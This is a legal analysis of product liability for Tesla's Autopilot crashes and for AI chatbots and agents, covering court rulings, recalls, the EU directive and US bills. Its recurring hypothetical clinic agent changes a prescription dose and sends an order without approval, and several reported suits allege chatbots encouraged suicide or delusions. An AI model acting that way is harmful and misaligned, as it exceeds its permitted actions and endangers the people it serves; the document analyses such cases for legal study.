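Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Model X veered out of its lane and hit a concrete barrier at more than 70 miles per hour. He was on a divided highway in Mountain View, California, the kind of road Autopilot was built for. His family's suit focused on marketing. They said Tesla had promoted Autopilot in ways that led owners to believe they did not have to stay vigilant, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024).

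Tesla could not argue that Huang had taken the car to the wrong place, but it had other evidence against him. He had apparently been playing a game on his phone. He had also texted family and friends that the car tended to veer off at the spot where he died, as Marquette Law School noted while the case was pending. Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum the day before the trial was due to start in April 2024. The settlement appears to have been the company's first over its driver-assistance software, according to Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024).

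Jeremy Banner's case concerned the use of Autosteer on a road it was not designed for. In 2019 he was driving a Model 3 on US 441 in Florida, a divided highway with cross traffic. He set the cruise control to 69 miles per hour, 14 above the limit, and switched on Autosteer. About ten seconds later the car drove under a semi-trailer crossing the road, killing him. The car had not braked, and it had detected no steering or pedal input from him for eight seconds. To activate Autosteer for the first time, Banner had to accept a message saying it was designed for highways with a center divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic.

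In 2023 the trial judge allowed Banner's estate to seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to limited-access highways and had monitored drivers through the steering wheel rather than with a camera. Bryant Walker Smith, a University of South Carolina law professor, said the judge's summary suggested "alarming inconsistencies" between what Tesla knew and how it marketed the car, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Judge finds evidence that Tesla, Musk knew about Autopilot defect*.

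A Florida appeals court reversed that decision in February 2025. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Kuntz (2025) wrote for the court that punitive damages in Florida require negligence as bad as criminal manslaughter, and that even gross negligence is not enough. The court found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", that it met all industry and regulatory standards and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. It added that Tesla could not be liable for leaving out technology "that it did not advertise and that did not exist".

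That last point is hard to apply to a road restriction, which General Motors' Super Cruise already had. Kuntz did not discuss whether Tesla could have added one. The ruling also did not affect the estate's claims for compensation, so it did not decide whether the missing restriction was a design defect. It matters to the Benavides appeal mostly for financial reasons. Punitive damages make up about four-fifths of that award, and the court could strike them without disturbing the jury's finding on liability.

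The Banner case settled before reaching a jury. The parties filed the confidential settlement on 7 July 2025, days before the Benavides trial, according to Stocktwits' *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit*.

### Settlements since August 2025

Within weeks of the Florida verdict, Tesla settled two California cases over crashes in 2019, according to Reuters' *Tesla settles two 2019 California autopilot crash lawsuits* (2025). In one, a Model 3 on Autopilot hit a Ford Explorer that was changing lanes on Interstate 880, killing 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado. That case was about a month from trial when Tesla settled, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). The other crash killed two people.

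In November 2025, five days before trial, Tesla settled with James Tran, whose Model Y had hit a police vehicle blocking a Texas freeway. Tran's case looked weak because Tesla alleged that he had been drinking at a casino and had dozed off at the wheel, and argued that he had no experts to prove that Autopilot was at fault, but the judge let the case proceed. Electrek's *Tesla settles another lawsuit over Autopilot crash, 4th since losing first trial* attributes Tesla's settlements partly to a wish to avoid handing over more internal evidence.

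Another settlement, reported in July 2026, concerned Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision. A Model Y using the system killed Johna Story, 71, after she got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around an earlier accident. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) calls hers the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

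The Mendoza case ended in a settlement in September 2026, after the judge had ruled on claims about Tesla's marketing. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 miles per hour, hit a fire truck parked across an interstate. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed facts but let the fraudulent misrepresentation claims proceed. He found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and held that the plaintiffs could sue over Musk's public statements, including that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver.

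Chhabria was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he did not find that anyone had been misled. His ruling is a useful contrast with Bloom's because a driver, unlike the bystanders in Benavides, may have relied on what Tesla said. Similarly, the clinic could try to sue over the developer's sales page even though its patient could not.

The settlements are weak evidence of whether Autopilot was defective, because their terms are secret and a company may settle to avoid legal costs, the release of embarrassing documents or the risk of another large award. Tesla had already settled Huang and Banner before the verdict, but the verdict probably raised the price of later settlements. Electrek puts Tesla's potential exposure in pending Autopilot and Full Self-Driving suits at up to $14.5 billion.

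A newer Texas case may test some of the same issues as Benavides. In June 2026, the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that had crashed into her home in Katy and killed her, alleging that the car's driver-assistance design was defective (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver, who like McGee had pressed the accelerator, had pushed it all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). The family will also need to prove a safer alternative design, which the Florida plaintiffs did not have to do.

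### Why Benavides came out differently

The most obvious difference is that the victims in Benavides were two bystanders. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The Benavides jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee, the driver. In most states, a driver who sued Tesla and received that share of the blame would have collected nothing. The bystanders had done nothing wrong, so McGee's share did not bar their claims.

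A plaintiff can still lose when the victim was innocent, because the plaintiff has to prove a defect and connect it to the crash before a jury divides up the blame. Molander and her son lost even though they were passengers and the boy in particular could hardly have been blamed for anything. The two sides in that case disagreed about whether Autopilot was on. In Benavides, Tesla accepted that it was, at least in part, and the plaintiffs had the car's logs.

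The Florida jury found against Tesla even though McGee had received warnings similar to those in Hsu, so warnings explain less about the verdicts than the Hsu jurors' comments might suggest. The Florida jurors had also heard that Tesla knew drivers were ignoring its limits on Autopilot, and that it could have enforced them.

The type of defect alleged probably mattered too. Hsu and Molander both said that the car had steered itself off course, a claim that requires evidence of what went wrong inside the software. The main claim in Benavides was that Autopilot should not have been available on that road. A plaintiff can prove that largely from the manual, the road and the maker's ability to tell where the car is. This approach is attractive for someone injured by an AI agent, because an agent's individual errors can be very hard to explain.

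Three verdicts can't show which of these differences was decisive, because the cases differed in all of them. The settlements also removed some of the best comparisons. In Banner, a jury would have considered the road restriction in a case where the driver had died instead of a bystander, and the Maldonado jury would have heard a case with an innocent victim on the kind of road Autopilot was meant for.

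### The federal inquiry and the 2023 recall

Concern about where drivers used Autopilot predates these trials, and Marquette University Law School traces it to Joshua Brown's death in 2016. Brown's Tesla, like Banner's three years later, drove into a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. The NTSB investigated Brown's crash and in 2017 issued recommendation H-17-41, which asked makers of Level 2 systems to add safeguards limiting the systems to the conditions they were designed for.

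The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations. A separate agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regulates vehicle safety and can require recalls. NHTSA opened an inquiry in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 211 of the crashes, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was at least ten. Most drivers braked in the last second before impact or not at all, even though they were passing Tesla's test of whether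 they were paying attention.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" that had combined weak driver monitoring with "permissive operating capabilities". In principle, a maker can correct that combination either by monitoring the driver more closely or by letting the system do less, for instance by confining it to fewer roads.

The recall took the first route. Tesla filed it on 12 December 2023 under the subject "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse", and it covered 2,031,220 cars, including the model and year McGee had driven. In the recall report, Tesla wrote that Autosteer was designed and intended for controlled-access highways, except when used with a separate feature for city streets. It conceded that the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" and estimated that 100 percent of the cars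 had the defect, as one would expect of a design problem. But it said it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the inquiry.

The remedy was an over-the-air software update. Depending on the car's hardware, it made visual alerts more prominent, simplified turning Autosteer on and off, and suspended Autosteer use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It also added checks when a driver engaged Autosteer, used it outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls such as stop signs.

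Tesla's remedy did not geofence Autosteer. The additional checks for other roads are based on the assumption that drivers will keep using it there. Six years after the NTSB asked for limits, the remedy still relied mostly on getting the driver's attention. By the end of 2025 it had reached 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 percent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

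"Defect" has a somewhat different meaning in a recall than in a lawsuit. NHTSA considers whether a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk across a fleet. It does not have to decide whether the defect caused one person's injury, how much the driver is to blame or what the victim should receive. Federal evidence rules also generally bar plaintiffs from using a fix made after an injury, such as a recall, to prove a defect, although they may use it to show that the fix was feasible if the maker disputes that.

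NHTSA's data also don't show whether Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes. Tesla receives automatic crash reports mostly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record. NHTSA therefore said the true crash rate with Autopilot engaged was uncertain. It based its conclusion on how avoidable the crashes were, not on a comparison with cars that lacked the system.

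### The second inquiry

NHTSA opened a new investigation, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024 to decide whether the recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes reported after the update and worrying results from the agency's first tests of updated cars. Tesla had also said that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could readily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same problems without making them part of the recall.

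This inquiry covers use "in environments the system is not designed for", which the recall addressed only through alerts and checks. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion by December 2026. Until it does, neither Tesla nor plaintiffs can cite a decision by the regulator on whether the remedy is adequate or a geofence is required.

NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Full Self-Driving in 2024, after Story's death, and moved it to a more advanced stage in 2026. The agency is examining whether the system fails to detect poor visibility from sun glare, dust or fog, or to warn drivers about it.

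### California's ruling on the name

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, brought a complaint against Tesla over its advertising. The complaint covered the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a May 2021 claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names for years, and about "Autopilot" since 2014.

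After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the California DMV, writing that Tesla had followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The department adopted the judge's findings on 16 December but softened the proposed penalty, a 30-day suspension of Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension by addressing its use of the name "Autopilot".

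Because this was a ruling on advertising law, the department did not have to find that Autopilot was badly designed or that the name had caused a crash. The ruling also dealt with advertisements that appeared after McGee had bought his car. NHTSA made a similar criticism in 2024, saying the name might lead drivers to trust the automation too much, but that was an observation by safety engineers and carried no penalty. In an injury case, the name would be evidence of what an ordinary consumer expected, and a jury could still decide, as Hsu's did, that the warnings had made the car's limits clear.

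Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. It dropped Autosteer from the features included with new cars, according to InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot*, which attributes the decision at least partly to the California case. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state and would keep its licenses.

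Tesla also had a commercial reason to drop the feature. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* notes that the change steered customers towards Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla was switching from an $8,000 purchase to a $99-a-month subscription.

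## Whether an AI agent is a product, and who counts as its maker

AI developers argue that chatbots are not products, an argument Tesla never made about the Model S. If a court accepts the developers' argument, the patient in the clinic example loses the design-defect claim before anyone has examined the design.

### Products, services and information

Section 402A covers only products. Someone injured by a service normally has to prove negligence, as a patient does when suing a doctor. If an AI agent counts as a service, a patient injured by one would lose advantages such as the consumer-expectations test in Florida and the Barker rule on the burden of proof in California. The patient would also have to persuade a judge that the developer owed a duty to a stranger.

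A plaintiff who loses the product argument may still have a negligence claim. In 2023, a California judge overseeing suits by young social media users ruled that the platforms were not products but let the users' negligence claim proceed.

The Restatements give only limited help with software. The 1965 text offers physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The 1998 text defines a product as "tangible personal property" that sellers distribute commercially. Other things, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. An AI agent somewhat resembles electricity because it reaches customers over a network and on subscription, but it also conveys information.

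Courts seldom treat information as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product claim against the publisher because it held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

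The same model seems closer to the chart when it acts as an agent and copies a dose into an order form, and closer to the encyclopedia when it answers a chatbot user's question about which mushrooms are safe.

### What Garcia decided

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, which Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued on 21 May 2025. The case concerned Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III started using the app at 14, and his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within months. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of its chatbots. Garcia sued the company that made the app, its two founders and Google.

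The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Judge Conway found the courts split over social media. One California judge had said Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge had let product claims proceed over particular functions of several platforms. Conway drew on Brookes v. Lyft, a 2022 Florida trial court decision in which the plaintiff, hit by a Lyft driver, said the company's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed.

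Garcia's complaint made both kinds of allegation. She objected to sexual conversations and to what the characters had said about suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content and had its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She held that the app is a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

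Secondary accounts of the order conflict. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reported that a chatbot is a product under Florida law, that its outputs are not protected speech and that Google's involvement makes it liable. The first claim omits the limit to design defects, and the other two present preliminary rulings as final. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* understates the ruling by saying that the product question remained open. Chambers more accurately describes the order as rejecting the defendants' categorical argument about software.

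Conway left open how to separate a chatbot's design from what it says. A missing age check is plainly design, but the human mannerisms included stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", which are part of the text the characters produce. Conway listed these mannerisms with the design choices and did not explain why they were not expression. A defendant could fairly argue that almost any objectionable sentence from a chatbot becomes a design defect if the plaintiff blames the training that produced it.

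The clinic's patient would have less trouble with this distinction than Garcia did. Accepting prescription work and sending an order without approval are functions of the agent, so objecting to them is like objecting to the missing age check. The wrong dose is information in a sense, but the pharmacy acted on it and nobody considered it as an idea.

The order is persuasive authority at most. Conway refused in July 2025 to certify it for an immediate appeal (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review it in that case. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope about how the cases will end. Goldman also considers it possible that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI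 industry".

### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive the characters' output. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, comparing the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a sales restriction on behalf of young male customers.

But Conway said the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, generates a chatbot's text. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, and Conway wanted to know how the two were alike. Speech in the constitutional sense expresses something, and she doubted that a model's output reflects a human's choice to express anything. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech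 at that stage, which left the company free to argue the point again with more evidence.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organization FIRE, calls this analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, because Conway had just accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive the text, and it isn't obvious why that right should depend on who or what wrote it.

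The developer of the clinic's agent would have a weaker free-speech defense than a chatbot company. A prescription order is meant to make a pharmacy dispense a drug, even though it consists of words. The approval step the patient wants also would not restrict what anyone can read.

Even if a court treats a model's output as speech, the developer may still be liable for it. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for defamation, alleging that its Bard chatbot had spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the case go ahead on 24 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel questions about AI for later. Defamation law compensates people for false statements, so Starbuck does not need to show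 that Bard is a product, and his case is of little use in analyzing design defects.

Developers may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability as the publisher of content someone else provided. Character Technologies did not raise this defense in Garcia, so the case did not test it. According to National Law Review, AI companies will probably raise it in other cases.

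Social media companies have had limited success with Section 230 when plaintiffs attack the design of a platform. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge again rejected the defense and sent three cases over young users' mental health towards trial. Section 230 covers content provided by someone else, so the defense is harder to make for text composed by a developer's own chatbot than for posts written by users.

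In the example, the agent changed the dose, so the harmful part of the order came from the agent. The clinic's developer might say that the dose came from the clinic's records, which would be a decent argument if the records were wrong.

### Chatbot cases since Garcia

OpenAI faces the largest group of suits. California's courts coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, and National Law Review lists the speech and Section 230 questions as undecided. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a software-based service, according to National Law Review. In Raine v. OpenAI, one of the California cases, it makes the separate defense that the user misused ChatGPT.

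A federal ruling against OpenAI in April 2026 is less important than it may seem. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His estate says the chatbot encouraged his delusions that she was plotting against him. Adams's estate had already sued in state court when Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case because much of it overlapped with the first.

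On 13 April, Seeborg refused to halt the federal case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a federal court may defer to a state court in this way only in exceptional circumstances. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he refused because the state case might not resolve the federal one. A design that encourages a user to harm himself may be a different defect from one that encourages him to harm someone else, and OpenAI may have known about one risk and not the other. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design is defective.

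OpenAI is defending three suits in a Florida federal court over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information it supplied (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow responds that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). These cases are likely to test Conway's distinction harder than Garcia did, because courts have been most reluctant to call factual information a product.

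Google makes a related argument in a suit by a father who blames its chatbot for his son's suicide. In May 2026 it told a court in San Jose that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). But a design claim concerns the model behind every conversation, just as a design claim about Autopilot concerns the system behind every journey, even though no two conversations or journeys are exactly the same.

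Most of these cases concern what a chatbot said to a person who then did something terrible, and none involves an agent that did someone's paperwork badly. They are harder than the clinic case on both speech and causation, so repeated losses by these plaintiffs would not necessarily defeat the patient's claim.

### Whose product it is

Even if a court agrees that the agent is a product, the developer may argue that the clinic built the system that caused the injury. The clinic connected the agent to patient records, wrote instructions for it and gave it access to the pharmacy's website.

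American law has two sets of rules for this situation, the first of which covers companies that supply a part of somebody else's product. Under Florida law, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets it out in Garcia, a component maker is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

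Google, which had neither made nor distributed the Character.AI app, relied on these rules in Garcia. Conway said Google would not be a component supplier merely because the app used technology similar to what Google had made public. But the plaintiff, Garcia, also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and computing services without which it could not run. Conway found these allegations enough for the claim to proceed. She contrasted them with a case in which a manufacturer had designed its car seats together with Saturn, and the court did not consider this substantial participation in the design of the car.

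The second set of rules concerns changes after sale. Section 402A applies only if the seller expects the product to reach the user "without substantial change" and the product does so. New York's highest court applied this requirement strictly in Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980). A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to suit its production process, and a 17-year-old worker caught his hand in the machine. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable, despite evidence that it knew about the hole. Courts in many other states are more willing to hold a manufacturer liable for a dangerous change it should have foreseen.

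The same New York court qualified its position six years later in Lopez v. Precision Papers. The manufacturer had sold a forklift with a removable overhead guard, and the plaintiff was driving it without the guard when a load fell on him. The court let the case continue because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately made the forklift usable without the guard.

The distinction between Robinson and Lopez could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose the agent holds every form for approval by default and the clinic bypasses that step. If the clinic used an off switch that the developer supplied, the case resembles Lopez. If a technician at the clinic wrote a script that clicked "approve" automatically, the developer can cite Robinson.

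In the original example the clinic did neither. It gave an office agent instructions and access to accounts, which is how every customer makes such an agent useful. That is hard to call a substantial change to the product, because the developer sells the agent for customers to configure. The clinic did use the agent for a different purpose, but that raises a question of misuse, and the developer is still the manufacturer.

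The developer's legal position would improve if another company sold the product to the clinic. If a software firm bought access to the developer's model, added a medical interface and sold the result to clinics as a refill assistant, the software firm would be the manufacturer of the finished product and the developer would be a component supplier. The developer could then rely on the general rule that a sound part with many uses, such as an ordinary valve, isn't defective and doesn't make its seller liable just because a buyer puts it into an unsuitable product.

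The patient could answer that a model that miscopies numbers is not a sound part for any use, or that the developer participated in the integration, for example by sending engineers to adapt the model to refill requests. Supplying the same interface to every customer probably wouldn't count as participation, but under Conway's reasoning, supplying technology and services tailored to one customer might.

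As a result, a developer that sells a finished agent to anyone who subscribes is more exposed to liability than one that sells the underlying model to specialist software firms, which is slightly odd if the model is identical and both developers know that clinics will use it. The patient can still sue the software firm, but that firm may have little money to pay damages.

### Laws and bills that answer these questions

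Legislators could settle both questions by statute, and the European Union has largely done so. In the United States, California has enacted a narrow law about defenses, but broader proposals have not passed. One is the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

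| Measure | Is AI a product? | Who answers for it? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Yes, along with other software | The developer, makers of defective components and anyone who substantially modifies the product | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | Does not say | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI may be a defendant and cannot blame its autonomy | In force since January 2026 |
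| AI LEAD Act | Yes | The developer, and in some cases the deployer | A Senate bill from September 2025, not enacted |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Yes, for frontier models | The developer, unless someone substantially altered the model | A template with no legal force |

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. Its definition of a product includes software, and its preamble applies this to AI systems whether customers run them on their own devices or use them through the cloud. The preamble also says that information is not a product, so European courts may have to draw a distinction like Conway's between an app and the ideas in it. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

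A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale, and safety requirements such as cybersecurity. This test resembles the American consumer-expectations test and does not formally require the plaintiff to prove an alternative design.

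Proof becomes easier for claimants. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

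The patient would want the agent's logs and the developer's records of how it tests the agent's handling of numbers. A business defendant may object that AI is so complex that almost every claimant could plead excessive difficulty, and the exception would then apply in most cases. That worry seems reasonable, but claimants must still show that a defect is likely, which should stop the weakest claims.

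Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. A developer that wrote "no clinical use" into its terms has presumably thought about clinical use. If its risk assessment covers the subject, the developer will struggle to argue that the clinic's change to the agent's purpose was unforeseen.

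The old rules continue to govern products that reached the market before 9 December. Because developers update their agents constantly, courts will have to decide when an update turns an existing agent into a new product. Presumably a major new model would do so but a spelling correction would not.

California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm. Both the clinic and the developer would lose that defense but keep their others, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

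This probably changes little. Software is not a legal person, so developers were never likely to escape liability by blaming the agent. A developer can still make the similar but more credible argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and a judge will have to decide when that amounts to blaming the agent.

Courts elsewhere are reaching similar conclusions without a statute like AB 316. Techdirt's *negligence* page reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal anti-hacking law. Techdirt notes that deciding which person is harder, and AB 316 doesn't settle that for injuries either.

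Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the **AI LEAD Act** in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and other failures. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended purpose. The clinic's use might well count as intentional misuse, because the clinic had agreed to terms that excluded clinical work.

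The bill's design standard is based on reasonable care and a reasonable alternative design, so plaintiffs' lawyers could complain that it gives them a product claim with much of the burden of a negligence claim. Developers could object that they would face federal suits on top of state ones. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

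The Future of Life Institute's model bill goes furthest in favor of injured people. It treats a frontier model as a product even if the developer delivers it as a service. It defines a frontier model as one that can work across at least two domains of human cognitive activity and could cause death, serious injury or comparable damage without meaningful human control. The bill also treats a model's harmful outputs as "the product of the model", whether or not anyone foresaw them, which would remove the distinction Conway drew between an app and its ideas. But a state cannot override the First Amendment or Section 230, so developers would raise the same objections under those laws.

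The bill also treats the developer as the manufacturer unless the developer proves that somebody else's substantial alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (extra training on the customer's own data), ordinary prompt configuration, and deployment within the parameters covered by the developer's documentation do not count as substantial alterations. The developer would surely point out that the clinic had gone outside those parameters. But it would still have to prove that the clinic modified the model in a way that was not reasonably foreseeable, and writing instructions for an agent is highly foreseeable.

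The Future of Life Institute would keep each state's existing tests for defectiveness and add factors for the court to consider. One is whether the model let a person approve each action, where that suited its level of autonomy. Another is whether the developer tested it in high-risk domains where people would foreseeably use it. These factors would greatly help the clinic's patient. Developers would also have to keep records for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

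There are serious objections to the bill. It imposes joint and several liability, so the patient could collect the full award from the developer even if the clinic was mostly to blame, and the developer would then have to recover the clinic's share from the clinic. It would also cover injuries that happen after it takes effect but involve models released years earlier, and a developer can't redesign a model that others have already downloaded. Its definition of a frontier model is loose enough to cover much smaller systems than the name suggests. The bill's supporters can answer that developers are the ones who know how their models behave, and that deployers often sign contracts that make them liable without being able to test what they are buying. The bill would void such contracts.

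Senators from both parties spent part of 2026 negotiating a broader AI safety law. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A House Democrat has separately circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

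For the patient, the override could matter more than the duty of care. Judges made most state product liability law long before AI, so a clause that displaced only state AI statutes would leave the design claim intact but might remove AB 316. A broader clause could remove the design claim too, and the patient would then depend on whatever right to sue Congress provided instead.

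## When misuse is foreseeable, and what terms of use can exclude

Even if a court accepts that the agent is a product and that the developer made it, the developer can argue that the clinic misused it. OpenAI has already argued misuse in court, in reply to the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Under a rule much older than software, a maker has to allow for foreseeable misuse, meaning use against its instructions that it should have anticipated, but not for every conceivable abuse.

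### What courts have expected makers to anticipate

In Ellsworth v. Sherne Lingerie (1985), a woman wore a nightgown inside out, so its pockets stuck out, and one caught fire when she reached over a lit stove. Maryland's highest court held that this use was foreseeable, since a manufacturer should know that people dress carelessly and stand too close to stoves.

The same court had gone further in Moran v. Fabergé (1975). A teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the flare burned a friend. The court said the company could be liable even if it could not have predicted the accident in detail. Cologne is flammable and people use it in homes where something may be burning, so a jury could find that the company should have warned them.

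LeBouef v. Goodyear (1980) is closer to the clinic's situation, because the product could do more than it could do safely. Ford had sold a Mercury Cougar that could go faster than 100 miles per hour on tires that were safe only up to 85. A driver who had been drinking took it past 100, and the tread came off a tire. He died and his passenger was injured. A federal appeals court applying Louisiana law upheld the finding of liability. Speed was a large part of the car's appeal, so Ford should have expected some buyers to drive that fast.

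Other plaintiffs have lost. In Venezia v. Miller Brewing (1980), an eight-year-old threw an empty beer bottle at a telephone pole and a piece of glass hit his eye. His lawyers argued that the brewer should have used thicker glass, but a federal appeals court ruled that it did not have to design bottles to be thrown. In Daniell v. Ford Motor Co. (1984), a woman climbed into the trunk of her car to end her life, changed her mind and was stuck there for nine days because the trunk had no inside latch. A federal judge in New Mexico ruled that Ford did not have to foresee this use of a trunk.

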